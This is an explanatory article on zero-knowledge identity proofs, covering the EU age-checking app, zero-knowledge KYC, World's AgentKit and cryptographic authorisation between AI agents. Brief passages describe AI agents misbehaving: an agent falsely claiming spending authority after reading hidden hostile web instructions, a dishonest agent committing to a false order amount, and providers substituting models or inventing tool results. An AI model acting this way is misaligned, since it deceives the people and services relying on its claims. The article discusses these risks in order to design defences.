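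Thirty proofs in three months is one every three days. People who need more have to go back to the issuer, which therefore learns roughly how often they visit restricted sites.

As with any single-use signatures, the issuer can also learn which sites a user visits if those sites share their records with it. The Commission accepts this risk, which it rates as low, assuming the system's operators take the necessary precautions. The EU's framework for digital wallets, which Geoghegan and colleagues quote, says this kind of tracking "cannot be fully eliminated" with salted hashes and calls zero-knowledge proofs the only viable remedy.

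With Longfellow or Vega, the site never receives the signature, so it has nothing to send the issuer. The site does learn which government signed the document, because it needs that government's public key. This could shrink the anonymity set to a few people for someone from a small country who reads an exile newspaper. Frigo and shelat say an extension of Longfellow could hide the issuer among those on an approved list.

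### Cancelling a document nobody can see

A government needs a way to cancel a digital licence if someone steals the phone that holds it. A site would normally check the licence number against a list of cancelled licences, but a zero-knowledge proof hides the number from the site.

The EU's specification relies on proofs expiring quickly and doesn't require revocation, so a stolen proof can remain valid for up to three months, although the thief would also need to get past the app's PIN. The Commission considers this acceptable because the proof shows only that somebody is over 18. It advises services that protect more important things to add revocation.

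Alternatively, the phone can prove that a licence isn't on the list by using signed pairs of neighbouring numbers, as in the earlier sanctions check. Frigo and shelat say that standard methods of this kind would work with Longfellow, but leave measuring their speed to future work. The phone should download the whole list, because asking the government about one number would reveal that the licence's owner was about to use it. The site must also require a recent list, or a thief could use one from before the theft.

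Theft of the issuer's signing key would be much worse, since the thief could then forge documents for any number of nonexistent adults. The proofs would hide which documents were fake, so the only way to stop the fraud would be to reject everything signed with that key. This would lock out honest people with documents from that issuer until they got new ones.

### Europe's age-checking app

In April 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said a free EU age-checking app was "technically ready" and used zero-knowledge proofs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders unveil privacy-focused app to tackle age checks and online risks*.

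The app's code was less finished than that suggests. Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* identifies a "critical trust gap" that undermines the app's security. Yivi, which makes its own identity wallet, later added that the app had gained an experimental version of Longfellow, but that it was enabled only in the demonstration build, so ordinary users would not have had its protection.

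The European Commission revised the specification in August. The *EU Age Verification Blueprint* now requires proofs of age to be presented using zero-knowledge proof, with the ordinary signed proof as a fallback. Issuers must also check that a request comes from a genuine, approved app. In its threat model, the Commission describes the published software as a reference implementation that is "not a production-ready service", and leaves further security work to whoever deploys it. That is hard to reconcile with "technically ready", although it is a reasonable way to publish software.

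The fallback is a weak point for people at risk. It helps people whose browser or site can't handle zero-knowledge proofs, but it gives the site a signature that the issuer can recognise. If a site can trigger the fallback just by claiming not to support these proofs, the sites that most want to track visitors will make that claim. The app should at least warn the user before it sends the weaker proof.

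Few Europeans can rely on the app yet. In August, France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland were piloting it as part of their national wallets, and other countries were still working on their versions. The Commission has recommended that every member state have at least one compliant system by 31 December 2026, as Inside Privacy's *EU Sets the Clock on Age Verification* explains, but countries can miss the date without breaking the law.

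The digital identity wallets are a separate, much broader project and will hold driving licences, diplomas and other documents. EU law requires each country to offer one by the end of 2026. Biometric Update reported in April that Luxembourg's national digital identity, for example, was on track to launch in December. In the version of the wallet framework that Geoghegan and colleagues quoted in late 2025, zero-knowledge proof was only a possible future addition. So a person may get stronger privacy when using a wallet to prove her age than when using the same wallet to prove she has a degree.

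Europeans may soon need these proofs much more often. Burt (2026) reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that the proposed EU KIDS Act would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services. The EU also plans to ban children under 13 from social media and enforce the ban with its age-verification app, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). If AI services have to check ages, adults who want to use a chatbot without giving their names will depend on how well the app works.

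### Adults who help, and critics who object

The Commission admits that the app can't stop an adult from passing a check for a child in the same room. In the default method, a Bluetooth check confirms that the phone making the proof is near the computer that needs it, which makes it harder for a stranger to sell proofs over the internet to children elsewhere. The Commission rejected continuous face scans as too invasive. It also decided to allow older phones without secure hardware, because excluding their owners seemed worse than the risk of someone copying a proof.

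The cryptographer Celi argues in *When ZKPs aren't enough and what it means for age verification policy* for examining the full architecture of such systems, not just the proof. The app, for example, shows the user which website is asking for a proof, so it must receive the name of every site where she uses it. A government that supplied the app, or could order its maker to change it, could have the app report those sites even though the proof was still sound. Publishing the code helps only if outsiders can also confirm that the app on people's phones was built from it.

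The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, opposes all mandatory age checks. It says that zero-knowledge proofs "push the burden of trust down the road", and someone must indeed still be trusted to issue the documents and write the app. But where the law already requires a check, a site that receives a proof doesn't hold identity cards that could leak. The stronger objection is one Cloudflare raised about its own tokens, that a tool that lets people prove something can lead to their being required to prove it. Such a requirement would shut out people without identity documents.

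### Zero-knowledge KYC

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges have to know much more about their customers than their age. Some companies say zero-knowledge proofs could replace the identity files that banks and exchanges keep. In *Zero-Knowledge KYC*, El Damaty (2026) argues that the law doesn't require these files, and that they are a result of the technology available in 2001, when the United States tightened its rules after the September 11 attacks. He works on Proof of Clean Hands, human.tech's alternative to such files.

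A customer shows her identity document once, to a central KYC processor. The processor checks that she is a real person and isn't on sanctions lists or other watchlists. The system then encrypts her identity and gives her a credential. She can use it to prove to a business that she is, say, over 18, not under sanctions and not a US person, without revealing her name.

The system also includes identity escrow, in which a network of independent operators holds shares of the encrypted data and a public blockchain contract sets the conditions for opening a record. El Damaty says this isn't a back door, because the conditions are public, the system logs every disclosure and nobody can open records in bulk.

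For now, though, a single organisation, the Holonym Foundation, authorises every decryption and sees the result. A daily limit slows decryption, but a government that coerced the foundation could still obtain one critic's name. Human.tech plans to require approval from several security and legal firms instead. The processor also sees each customer's documents, and customers must trust it not to keep a readable copy. El Damaty acknowledges that the encrypted records will need stronger encryption before large quantum computers arrive.

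His claim about the law is only partly right. American banks don't have to keep a scan of a customer's passport, but they must record its number. They must also keep the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number for five years after the account closes. A bank that received only an anonymous proof would break this rule, even if the proof was valid.

European rules are stricter about copies but slightly more flexible about how the information is stored. Under a regulation that applies from July 2027, banks and crypto companies must keep copies of the documents and information they used to check a customer, normally for five years after the relationship ends. They may keep a reference to the information instead, as long as nobody can alter the information and they can give it to the authorities immediately. A sealed record held elsewhere might qualify, but probably not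 if opening it requires a foundation's permission and counts towards a daily limit. The regulation also bans anonymous accounts, so the company would still have to know whose account it was.

When a customer sends cryptocurrency from one European company to another, the rules require the sender's name to go with it, whatever the amount. El Damaty's promise that "the party you transact with learns nothing about who you are" can't hold for these transfers. The same rules would limit any other zero-knowledge KYC system, including the one the blockchain company StarkWare demonstrated in June 2026.

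Proof of Clean Hands makes more sense where no regulated company has to identify the customer, such as when people use a blockchain program directly. A bridge that moves funds between blockchains already uses it, which adds screening that might not otherwise happen. A security firm audited that bridge in May 2026. A bank could also identify a customer once and let her use a zero-knowledge proof to show shops that it has done so. The shops wouldn't need to keep files on her, but the bank would still have its own, which a thief could steal.

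### When the issuer is the danger

All these systems require a state-issued identity document. Zero-knowledge proofs can prevent the state from learning where someone uses the document, but they can't help someone if the state won't issue one.

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Some are stateless, meaning that no country considers them its citizens. Most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, have been stateless since the country's 1982 citizenship law. If a site accepts only government documents, a Rohingya adult whose government refuses to give her one can't prove to the site that she is over 18, even with better cryptography.

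States also revoke identity documents. In February 2023, Nicaragua stripped more than 300 opponents of their nationality, including the novelists Sergio Ramírez and Gioconda Belli. Hong Kong has cancelled the passports of exiled activists. Whether a proof based on a revoked document still works depends on how the system handles revocation.

Suppose the journalist fled with a passport that has eight years left, and her old government cancels it. The chip still holds the government's signature, which nobody can erase remotely. If a site checks only the signature and the expiry date, she can keep using the passport until it expires. If the site also requires proof that the passport isn't on the list of cancelled passports, her government can lock her out of every such site with one entry. When the list contains only document numbers, a site can't tell whether the government cancelled a passport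 because it was stolen or because its owner criticised a minister.

Digital documents give her government more control than the chip does. If it runs the wallet, it can refuse to load her documents onto a new phone. If her proof expires every three months, the government can also turn her away at each renewal without having to announce a cancellation.

Sites could reduce this danger by ignoring cancellations from governments that abuse them, but they would then also accept passports that really were stolen. Somebody would have to decide which governments to distrust, and a small archive is badly placed to do that. For a check as minor as "over 18", the archive could ignore the cancellation list, since cancelling a passport doesn't change its owner's age.

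A state can also issue documents for people who don't exist. British police concluded that two of the three Russian military intelligence officers charged over the 2018 Salisbury poisoning travelled on genuine Russian passports in false names. A zero-knowledge proof from one of those passports would be valid. A state willing to do this thousands of times could overwhelm any system that counts one passport as one person, including the passport-based polls that dissidents run.

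For many exiles, the best remedy is a document from another government. Countries that have joined the UN's refugee and statelessness conventions can issue travel documents to refugees and stateless people living there lawfully, and these often contain a chip with signed data, like a passport's. If the archive accepted them, the journalist could prove her age or country of residence without her old government's help. People waiting for an asylum decision may not have such a document yet, and those still inside the country that persecutes them can't get one. For them, the archive would have to accept a statement from a press union, a charity or someone else who knows them.

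## World's AgentKit: proving that one human stands behind an agent

World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded under the name Worldcoin, scans people's irises to make sure that each person enrols only once. Almost everybody has an iris that a camera can photograph, including people whose government won't give them a passport. Since March 2026, World's AgentKit software has let an AI agent show a website that an enrolled person stands behind it. The site can then limit what each person does, however many agents they run.

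### Personhood credentials

World ID, the credential people get after the scan, is an example of what *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) calls a personhood credential. It lets its holder prove that they are a real person without revealing anything else about themselves. Adler and colleagues worried that AI-run accounts were becoming hard to tell from people and cheap enough to run in huge numbers. Even crude bots had sent nearly 18 million comments to a US regulator's 2017 consultation on net neutrality. The proposed defence relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

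The issuer of a personhood credential must give each person at most one, and must limit the damage if one is sold or stolen, for example by making credentials expire. The holder must be able to use a different pseudonym with each service, so that nobody can connect the pseudonyms even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace where AI assistants post listings and negotiate. Each assistant proves that a real person has delegated to it. If it cheats somebody and its owner does nothing about it, the marketplace suspends the owner's credential, which shuts out the owner's other assistants. The marketplace could also spot a buyer who sends several assistants with low offers to make the seller doubt the asking price.

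The paper concedes that this doesn't help a victim who needs a name to sue. It also predicts that trustworthy owners will verify their agents even when nobody requires it, which would make unverified agents look suspect. An exiled journalist who won't let a company scan her eyes would look suspect too.

Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, and an employee of Tools for Humanity, which develops World, contributed to the paper's ideas. The paper says it doesn't endorse World or any other system.

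### From an iris to a commitment

To enrol, a person looks into an Orb, a metal sphere with cameras inside. Software turns the pattern of each iris into an iris code, a long string of bits. Two photographs of one eye never give exactly the same code, so World has to count the bits that differ instead of just comparing hashes. For example, the short codes 1011001110 and 1011011110 differ in one place out of ten and probably come from the same eye, whereas codes from unrelated eyes differ in about half their places.

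The comparison has to be extremely accurate because World checks each newcomer against everyone already enrolled. If one in a million comparisons wrongly matched unrelated eyes, a newcomer would falsely match about 18 people in a database of 18 million.

World says it doesn't keep the photographs by default and splits each iris code into shares held by separate organisations, much as Mozilla would split its reports on Anchors between two servers. The organisations can compare codes together without any of them seeing a complete code, but they could reconstruct every code if they colluded.

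The person's phone also creates a secret, and a public registry stores its hash, the identity commitment. As the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), the phone then computes a number called a nullifier from the secret and the site's name, and proves in zero knowledge that the same secret produced one of the commitments in the registry. According to the code documentation on Docs.rs, World also includes the action in the calculation, so one site can get separate nullifiers for voting and for buying a ticket.

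Outsiders have to trust World not to add commitments that belong to nobody, because they can't tell these from real ones in a registry of hashes. Adler and colleagues list fraud by the issuer among the main threats to any such system.

### What the agent sends

AgentKit extends x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web pages and services. A site replies to a request with a price, and the agent pays in a digital currency pegged to the dollar and repeats the request. A World Foundation engineer points out in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that payment doesn't stop one buyer from taking everything. Agents with enough money could buy every ticket to a concert.

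Accounts of how AgentKit proves that there is a human behind an agent differ. Niels (2026), in *World AgentKit Explained*, writes that the agent gives each service a zero-knowledge proof. The instructions for developers in Browserbase's *AgentKit quickstart* describe something simpler. Browserbase rents out web browsers for agents to use, and its system works like this:

1. The owner, who has already been to an Orb, enters a command with the address of the agent's digital wallet and approves the registration in World's phone app.
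2. AgentBook, a registry on a public blockchain, records that the wallet belongs to a verified human.
3. Before requesting a browser, the agent writes a short message containing the web address it is calling, a random number and an expiry time five minutes away. It signs this with the wallet's private key.
4. Browserbase works out from the signature which wallet signed, and looks that wallet up in AgentBook.

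The agent therefore sends an ordinary digital signature. The zero-knowledge proof seems to be used only at registration, where it hides which identity commitment belongs to the owner.

A developer who added AgentKit to an email service, Pico (2026), in *Human-Verified Agent Email*, published the code, which shows what a service gets from the lookup. AgentBook returns an "anonymous human ID", and the service counts free emails against it. Each person gets three, so someone with 100 agents still gets three in total. (The code reads the count before sending an email and updates it afterwards, so agents that all sent at the same instant might get a few more.)

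### What a site can link

A site can tell which agents belong to one person, because they all lead to the same human ID. World intends this, since the per-person limit wouldn't work otherwise. But if the journalist uses one agent to collect documents from the archive and another to comment there under a pseudonym, the archive can tell that both have the same owner, even if they use separate wallets.

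Different sites can probably link her as well. Pico's code looks up a human ID using only the wallet's address and blockchain, not the name of the requesting site, so every site appears to get the same ID.

| | World ID proof | AgentKit request |
|---|---|---|
| What the site receives | Zero-knowledge proof and nullifier | Signature and wallet address |
| What the site counts | A number specific to that site and action | A human ID, apparently the same everywhere |
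| What two sites learn by comparing records | Nothing about who matches whom | Which visits came from one person |

If so, AgentKit doesn't meet the unlinkable use requirement, even though the World ID underneath it was designed to. AgentBook is also on a public blockchain, so the journalist's old government could look up any wallet address it found in a site's logs. If she had bought currency for one of her wallets through an exchange that knew her name, the government could connect her name to all her agents.

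She gets some protection if she reaches the sites through a company such as Browserbase, which says the websites its browsers visit see neither the wallet nor the World ID. But she would then have to trust Browserbase, which sees her wallet and runs the browser.

World could fix the problem by having her phone make a separate World ID proof for each site, with the agent's public key included in it. Each site would get its own nullifier and could still cap the number of her agents. But her phone would have to take part at every new site, as with proofs from a digital licence. In September 2026 World released an open-source toolkit for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones, for age checks, digital identity and similar uses (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). The toolkit may make this fix easier to build, but sites would also have to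 stop using the AgentBook lookup.

### Hats and other uses

World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and 10 million users in June 2025. By AgentKit's launch, it had verified nearly 18 million people, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. That is about 0.2% of the world's population. World doesn't appear to have published how many agents these people have registered.

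Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. At the time, World was announcing new or expanded links with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify.

AgentKit was at first a tool for developers, but in June World opened it to anyone with a verified World ID and a supported agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, Unchained reported. As a demonstration, World offered 500 hats, one per person. People's agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, and buyers in four countries claimed all 500. Nobody got a second hat by creating a second agent. This is decent evidence that AgentKit can enforce a limit of one per person, but it barely tests whether people would get around the limit by paying to use a stranger's World ID, since few would do that for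 a hat.

### Why regulators object to the scans

At least ten countries have investigated or banned World, according to Quartz. These are some of the main decisions:

| Date | Authority | Main objections | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Spain's data protection agency | Too little information, scans of minors, no way to withdraw consent | Stop collecting data for up to three months |
| May 2024 | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | Unnecessary collection of face and iris images, kept for up to ten years | Stop scanning |
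| September 2024 | South Korea's privacy commission | Poor notice of how World used the data and sent it abroad | Fines of about 1.1 billion won |
| December 2024 | Bavaria's data protection office | No adequate way to delete iris data | Provide deletion that complies with EU law |
| January 2025 | Brazil's data protection authority | Payment in cryptocurrency undermines free consent | Stop paying for scans |
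| May 2025 | Kenya's High Court | No proper impact assessment, and consent obtained through payment | Delete the data |

World says it follows the law everywhere it operates. It asked a Spanish court to suspend the ban and lost. It also appealed against the Bavarian decision, arguing that it largely concerned methods World had already replaced and that iris codes split into shares are anonymous.

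The argument over deletion is hard to settle because World relies on stored iris codes to stop people from enrolling twice. If it deletes someone's code completely, that person can enrol again under a new identity, even if every site has banned them for fraud. If it keeps the code, people can't fully withdraw from a system that holds data about a part of their body they can't change. Shorter-lived credentials wouldn't solve this, since World would still need the old codes to recognise people who came back.

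A ban protects people from careless collection, but a hostile government could also use one to keep its critics out. Adler and colleagues warn that a government could do this by controlling the special hardware a system needs. The exiled journalist could visit an Orb in her new country, but a source still living under the government she fled might not have one to visit.

### One secret that exposes everything

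Buterin argues that one identity per person is dangerous even if the cryptography works perfectly and nobody leaks anything. People now protect themselves by having several accounts, and he estimates that an average person can get about five Google accounts. A site that gives every person one permanent number allows each person only one account, so a user has to choose between her public name and her pseudonym.

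The greater danger is coercion. Suppose a border officer orders the journalist to show all her accounts. Today she can show two and keep quiet about the rest, because the officer can't be sure how many she has. If she has to hand over the secret behind a one-per-person identity, the officer can calculate her number at every site, as with any nullifier. He also knows he has found everything, because she can't have a second identity. Deleting an account from her phone before the journey wouldn't help, since he could still use the secret to find it.

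Governments already make demands of this kind. Buterin points out that the United States has started to require some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Employers and websites could make similar demands.

One defence is for the user and the site to calculate each number together, each using their own secret. Neither the journalist nor an officer who had taken her secret could then prove what her number was without the site's help. But the site would have to be online and willing to take part, and the officer could still make her log in while he watched.

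An officer who seizes her unlocked phone can already read the accounts she uses on it, but not an account she opens only on a computer hidden at a friend's house. One-per-person identity removes that protection. AgentKit may make things even worse, because anyone who learns the address of one of her wallets could use the human ID to find her other agents without needing her secret.

Adler and colleagues suggest that a site could allow, say, three unlinked accounts per credential, which would let the journalist keep a pseudonym. Buterin objects that if everybody knows the fixed limit, the officer would ask for all three accounts.

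### Several identities instead of one

Buterin's ideal is for N identities to require N² units of money or effort. Three would then require 9 units, and a thousand would require a million. The journalist could get a few pseudonyms, but it would be very hard for a company to get the thousand it needed to flood a poll with votes.

The square comes from an argument about voting. Someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times as many votes, and each vote is worth ten times as much to them because they have ten times as much at stake. They therefore gain a hundred times as much from voting, so a price proportional to the number of votes is too weak to restrain them.

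Charging this price directly seems hard. To know that an identity is someone's tenth, the seller would need a record of the other nine, and an officer could demand that record. Buterin instead wants many overlapping identity systems, with none of them dominant. A person might have a passport, a World ID, an old Google account and friends who vouch for them in a network such as Circles. The first one or two are easy to get and each further one takes more effort, roughly as he wants. An officer can't tell how many a person has. People who can't use one system may also be able to use another, since someone with an injured eye may have a passport and a stateless person may have a World ID.

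Accepting several issuers weakens protection against Sybil attacks, as PACT's many Anchors do, because one person may be able to open three accounts on a site that accepts three issuers. Adler and colleagues think this is tolerable, since three accounts do far less harm than a hundred. They suggest that sites could look for issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as two states that each issue credentials only to their own residents.

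The same problem affects agents. Self Protocol's *Self Agent ID* is another registry that ties agents to people, and its example code limits each person to three agents. If a site accepted both this and AgentKit and allowed three agents under each, someone enrolled in both could run six. The two registries could check for people enrolled in both, but that would create the link between identities that the journalist wants to avoid.

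IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, adds that weak signals such as email addresses are easy to fake in bulk. Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, deals with this by combining several of them into a score. That works against spammers, but someone who needs all her signals to reach a site's threshold has none left for a second account there.

Buterin warns that this protection disappears if one system gets close to universal use, because sites can then refuse the others. World ID is far from universal use globally, but a popular site could decide at any time to accept only World ID.

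### Rented and stolen credentials

Straw owners are a problem for World too. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent each. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in creating accounts was worth $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year. In 2023, traders in China were reportedly selling World IDs registered by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, some for about $30.

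At that price, a limit per person may not stop a professional. Suppose a concert allows two tickets each. A tout who wants 1,000 tickets needs 500 identities, which cost $15,000, or $15 a ticket. If the tickets resell for $100 above face value, the tout still makes a good profit and can reuse the identities for the next concert. But limits do make identities scarcer and so more expensive, as Adler and colleagues argue, and a scheme that earns a few cents per account would lose money.

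AgentKit makes renting out a World ID easier in one respect, because the owner can keep her phone and her secret and only has to register the renter's wallet, which takes one approval in the app. After that single registration, Browserbase's gateway checks only that the wallet is in AgentBook. If the renter's agent abuses a site, the ban applies to the owner's human ID, and so to her own agents too. Someone who expects to need her World ID later may therefore refuse to rent it out, but a person who enrolled only for the money has little to lose.

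A government can also get credentials without buying them, by ordering soldiers or students to enrol and register its agents. Each agent would have a real, unique human behind it, so a site that counts people would detect nothing wrong.

Theft is simpler, because the agent needs its wallet's private key to sign. The Browserbase guide tells developers to keep the key in a setting on the computer that runs the agent, and it allows the same key to control the agent's money. A thief who copied the key with malicious software could spend the owner's funds and pass as her agent. The owner would keep her World ID, because the thief wouldn't get the secret on her phone, but a site might already have banned her human ID for what the thief did.

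### Can an agent pass its delegation on?

An agent can't register another agent in AgentBook, because its owner has to approve each wallet in World's app. But it can let another agent use its registration by sharing its private key or by signing messages on request. The signed message contains the address being called and expires after five minutes. It doesn't specify which agent will use it, what the owner has authorised or how much that agent may spend. A site that received the message would treat the second agent as the first, and any penalty would fall on the first agent's owner, who might not know the second agent exists.

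Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains that a valid proof gets the agent a "Verified" browser, a type that companies filtering out bots recognise. Browserbase checks the proof only when it creates the session, then returns a link to the browser. Anyone with the link can use the browser until the session ends, without a further signature.

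## Agents that prove their properties to other agents

AgentKit shows a website that an enrolled person stands behind an agent, but not what that person has allowed the agent to do. The website may be using an agent too. Suppose the archive's sales agent asks the exiled journalist's research agent whether it may spend €12 on a court file. The research agent can answer "yes", but a language model may write that even if it's false, especially if it has just read a web page containing hidden hostile instructions. The research agent could instead send the journalist's full instructions and account balance, but that would tell the archive far more than it needs.

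*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) builds and tests a third option, in which one agent sends another a proof that a rule is satisfied.

### A limit check between two agents

Gopalakrishna's example is a trading firm. One agent wants to place a client's order for $7.35 million. A second agent, which handles risk, must check that the order is within a $10 million limit but doesn't need to know the amount.

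1. The firm's compliance staff write the rule and sign it. Agents can't supply their own rules, because a hijacked agent would choose a very loose one.
2. A gateway, which is a small program with no language model in it, issues a random number for this order and this rule.
3. A program that sits next to the order data commits to the amount and proves in zero knowledge that it is within the limit.
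4. The gateway checks the proof, logs the result and tells the risk agent to allow the order.

The toy group from Schnorr's proof shows how the gateway can check a number it can't see. Suppose the limit is 10 and the order is 7. The program picks a random exponent, 4, and commits to the order by computing 2⁷ × 3⁴ modulo 23, which is 18. The gateway divides 2¹⁰ by 18, also modulo 23, and gets 16. This is a commitment to the unused part of the limit, 3, although the gateway knows neither the 7 nor the 3. The program then uses range proofs, like those in ACT, to show that neither hidden number is negative. If the order were 12, the unused part would be −2 and the proof would fail.

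The design also covers list membership and combinations of rules, but Gopalakrishna measured only numerical checks. The proofs travel over two common protocols, the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools, and Agent2Agent, through which agents give each other tasks. Neither protocol has a place for a proof, so Gopalakrishna added an attachment to both. A server that expects the attachment refuses any request without it.

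A range proof for a 32-bit number was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check on one virtual processor core. A limit check needs two range proofs, so it probably takes about twice as long, which is still short compared with the time a language model takes to reply. The gateway also passed eleven adversarial tests, in which Gopalakrishna altered proofs, reused them for other orders and tried to register unsigned rules.

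The gateway hides the amount but puts the agents' identities in every proof and log entry. That suits a single firm, but an archive that wanted to protect its customers would have to add anonymous credentials.

### When the input is false

A valid proof shows that the committed number is within the limit, but not that it matches the one in the firm's order system. A dishonest agent with a $12.5 million order could commit to $7.35 million and produce a valid proof that this number is under the $10 million limit. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a bigger obstacle than speed.

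Closing this gap requires someone who knows the true value to vouch for it. The order system could run the proof program itself, or sign the amount before an agent handles it. A bank could sign a balance, and a press union could sign a membership. Any of them could lie or be hacked, and the bank would also learn that its customer uses an agent.

For sources that won't sign their data, *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses zkTLS, a technique that proves a particular website sent certain data over its ordinary encrypted connection. This means the agent can't have made the data up, though the data could still be wrong.

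Gopalakrishna's remedy is to run the proof program in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it is running. The statement contains a hash that covers the commitment, and the proof depends on a hash of the statement, so nobody can replace one without the other. But Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a stand-in for the hardware. The test shows that the steps fit together, but the stand-in provides no security because anyone can work out its signing key. Someone could feed false data even to a real enclave unless its encrypted connection ran all the way to the order system.

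### Authorising an agent's key

When the question is whether the research agent may spend €12, the person who can sign the answer is the journalist. She can delegate her authority to the agent like this:

1. The agent generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. She signs a statement that this public key may buy court records, spend up to €40 and act until Friday evening.
3. The agent sends the archive her statement, and signs a random number from the archive to show that it has the private key.
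4. The archive checks both signatures, the action, the price and the date, and whether she has cancelled the statement.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) fit this into the log-in systems that websites already use. In their scheme, an ID-token from the user's log-in provider describes the user, an Agent-ID token describes the agent, and a delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets the limits. South and colleagues want every authorisation linked to the digital identity of the person who gave it, so that somebody is accountable. Most parts of the scheme therefore reveal something about the user, but a zero-knowledge proof could replace them.

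| Part | What it can reveal | What a proof could show instead |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID-token | Her name, email address or account | A recognised body vouches for the owner |
| Her signature | The same public key at every site | An owner with such a credential signed |
| Agent-ID token | A unique identifier for the agent | The agent has the authorised key |
| Permitted actions | Everything the agent may do, perhaps including the subject of her story | This request is allowed |
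| Limit and expiry | An exact amount and time, which may be unusual enough to recognise | The fee is covered and the time hasn't run out |
| Check with the log-in provider | To the provider, which site her agent is using | Her statement isn't on a cancellation list that the agent downloaded |

Hasbini (2026), in *Authorization Without Disclosure*, proposes hiding the whole statement, so that the archive learns only "allow" or "deny" and not which hidden condition failed. This helps, but a seller could still work out her limit by raising the price until her agent's proof failed, so her agent should produce proofs only for published prices. Hasbini was still building a working version in May 2026.

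A signed limit also doesn't track total spending. If the agent showed the €40 statement to ten archives and bought a €12 file from each, it would spend €120 without breaking the limit at any of them. *Provable Authority* (2026) solves this by reserving money against a total before issuing a single-use permission, but somebody then has to keep a record of her spending. A payment company could avoid the need for that record by giving her a credential with a hidden balance, as in ACT.

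### Tying the owner to the code

An agent can have a genuine owner and valid authority but run the wrong software, because a thief who steals its private key can use the key with any program. Binding Agent ID, a system by Lin and colleagues, includes a hash of the agent's program in its identity.

1. The owner passes an identity check, and a zero-knowledge proof of the result opens an account on a public blockchain. The owner then registers the agent there, with hashes of its program and settings.
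2. To start the agent, the owner looks into a camera. The software proves that the new measurements of the face are close enough to the stored ones, without revealing either.
3. The agent proves that its settings match the registered hash.
4. At each turn of a conversation, the agent proves that the registered program handled that turn correctly. Each proof also covers the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder turns.

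On an Apple M1 computer, the face check took 15 seconds, the settings check took 31 seconds, and each turn took about 40 seconds. Starting the agent and completing three turns took 2 minutes and 43 seconds. Checking the last proof took 93 milliseconds. That proof was 1.2 megabytes and had grown by about 250 kilobytes a turn. At that rate, the final proof for a 100-turn task would be about 25 megabytes. Registering the owner and the agent costs about 43 times as much in blockchain fees as a simple payment.

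The face check proves that two lists of numbers are similar, but not that one of them came from a picture just taken, so a thief who copied the stored list could apparently submit it as the new one. When the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, zkTLS can show that the reply came from that company, such as OpenAI, but not which model produced it.

Lin and colleagues want an agent's actions to be "irrefutably traceable" to its owner, which would help a defrauded customer. For the journalist, their proposal has much the same drawback as AgentKit, because the blockchain publicly links all her agents, even though it hides her legal name.

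### Which model is running?

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, warn against treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A press union's signature is evidence about the principal, in this case a journalist, and the journalist's signature is evidence of the agent's authority. Neither signature establishes which model the agent runs or what tests that model has passed.

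An archive selling court files has little reason to care which model is behind an agent, but a hospital's agent might need evidence about another agent's model before sending it patient records. There are three main ways to provide that evidence.

The developer or a testing laboratory can sign a statement that a model with a certain hash passed a certain test. This requires almost no resources, but it doesn't show that the agent's operator is running that model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a dishonest provider could substitute another model or invent tool results.

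With **secure hardware**, the operator runs the model in an enclave, and the manufacturer vouches for the chip. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), a full check took about 1.2 seconds. A laboratory can also run its tests inside such hardware, which then provides evidence of how the scores were produced. The hospital has to trust the manufacturer and whoever can physically reach the machine. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's guarantee for its H100 chips excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which a government could carry out in a data centre on its own territory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) adds that the enclave does not protect outside tools.

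With a **proof of execution**, the operator proves mathematically that a particular model produced the reply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for about 6.4 cents. Gopalakrishna had ruled out such proofs for agents in August 2026 based on a figure that is now out of date, about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. It isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 such proofs would leak the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are public.

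Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights hidden. It handles a model with about 400 billion parameters at roughly 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof checks only the next token of a reply.

| Method | Approximate cost | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature | Under a millisecond to check | The developer or tester, and whoever runs the agent |
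| Secure hardware | 1.2 seconds per check | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access |
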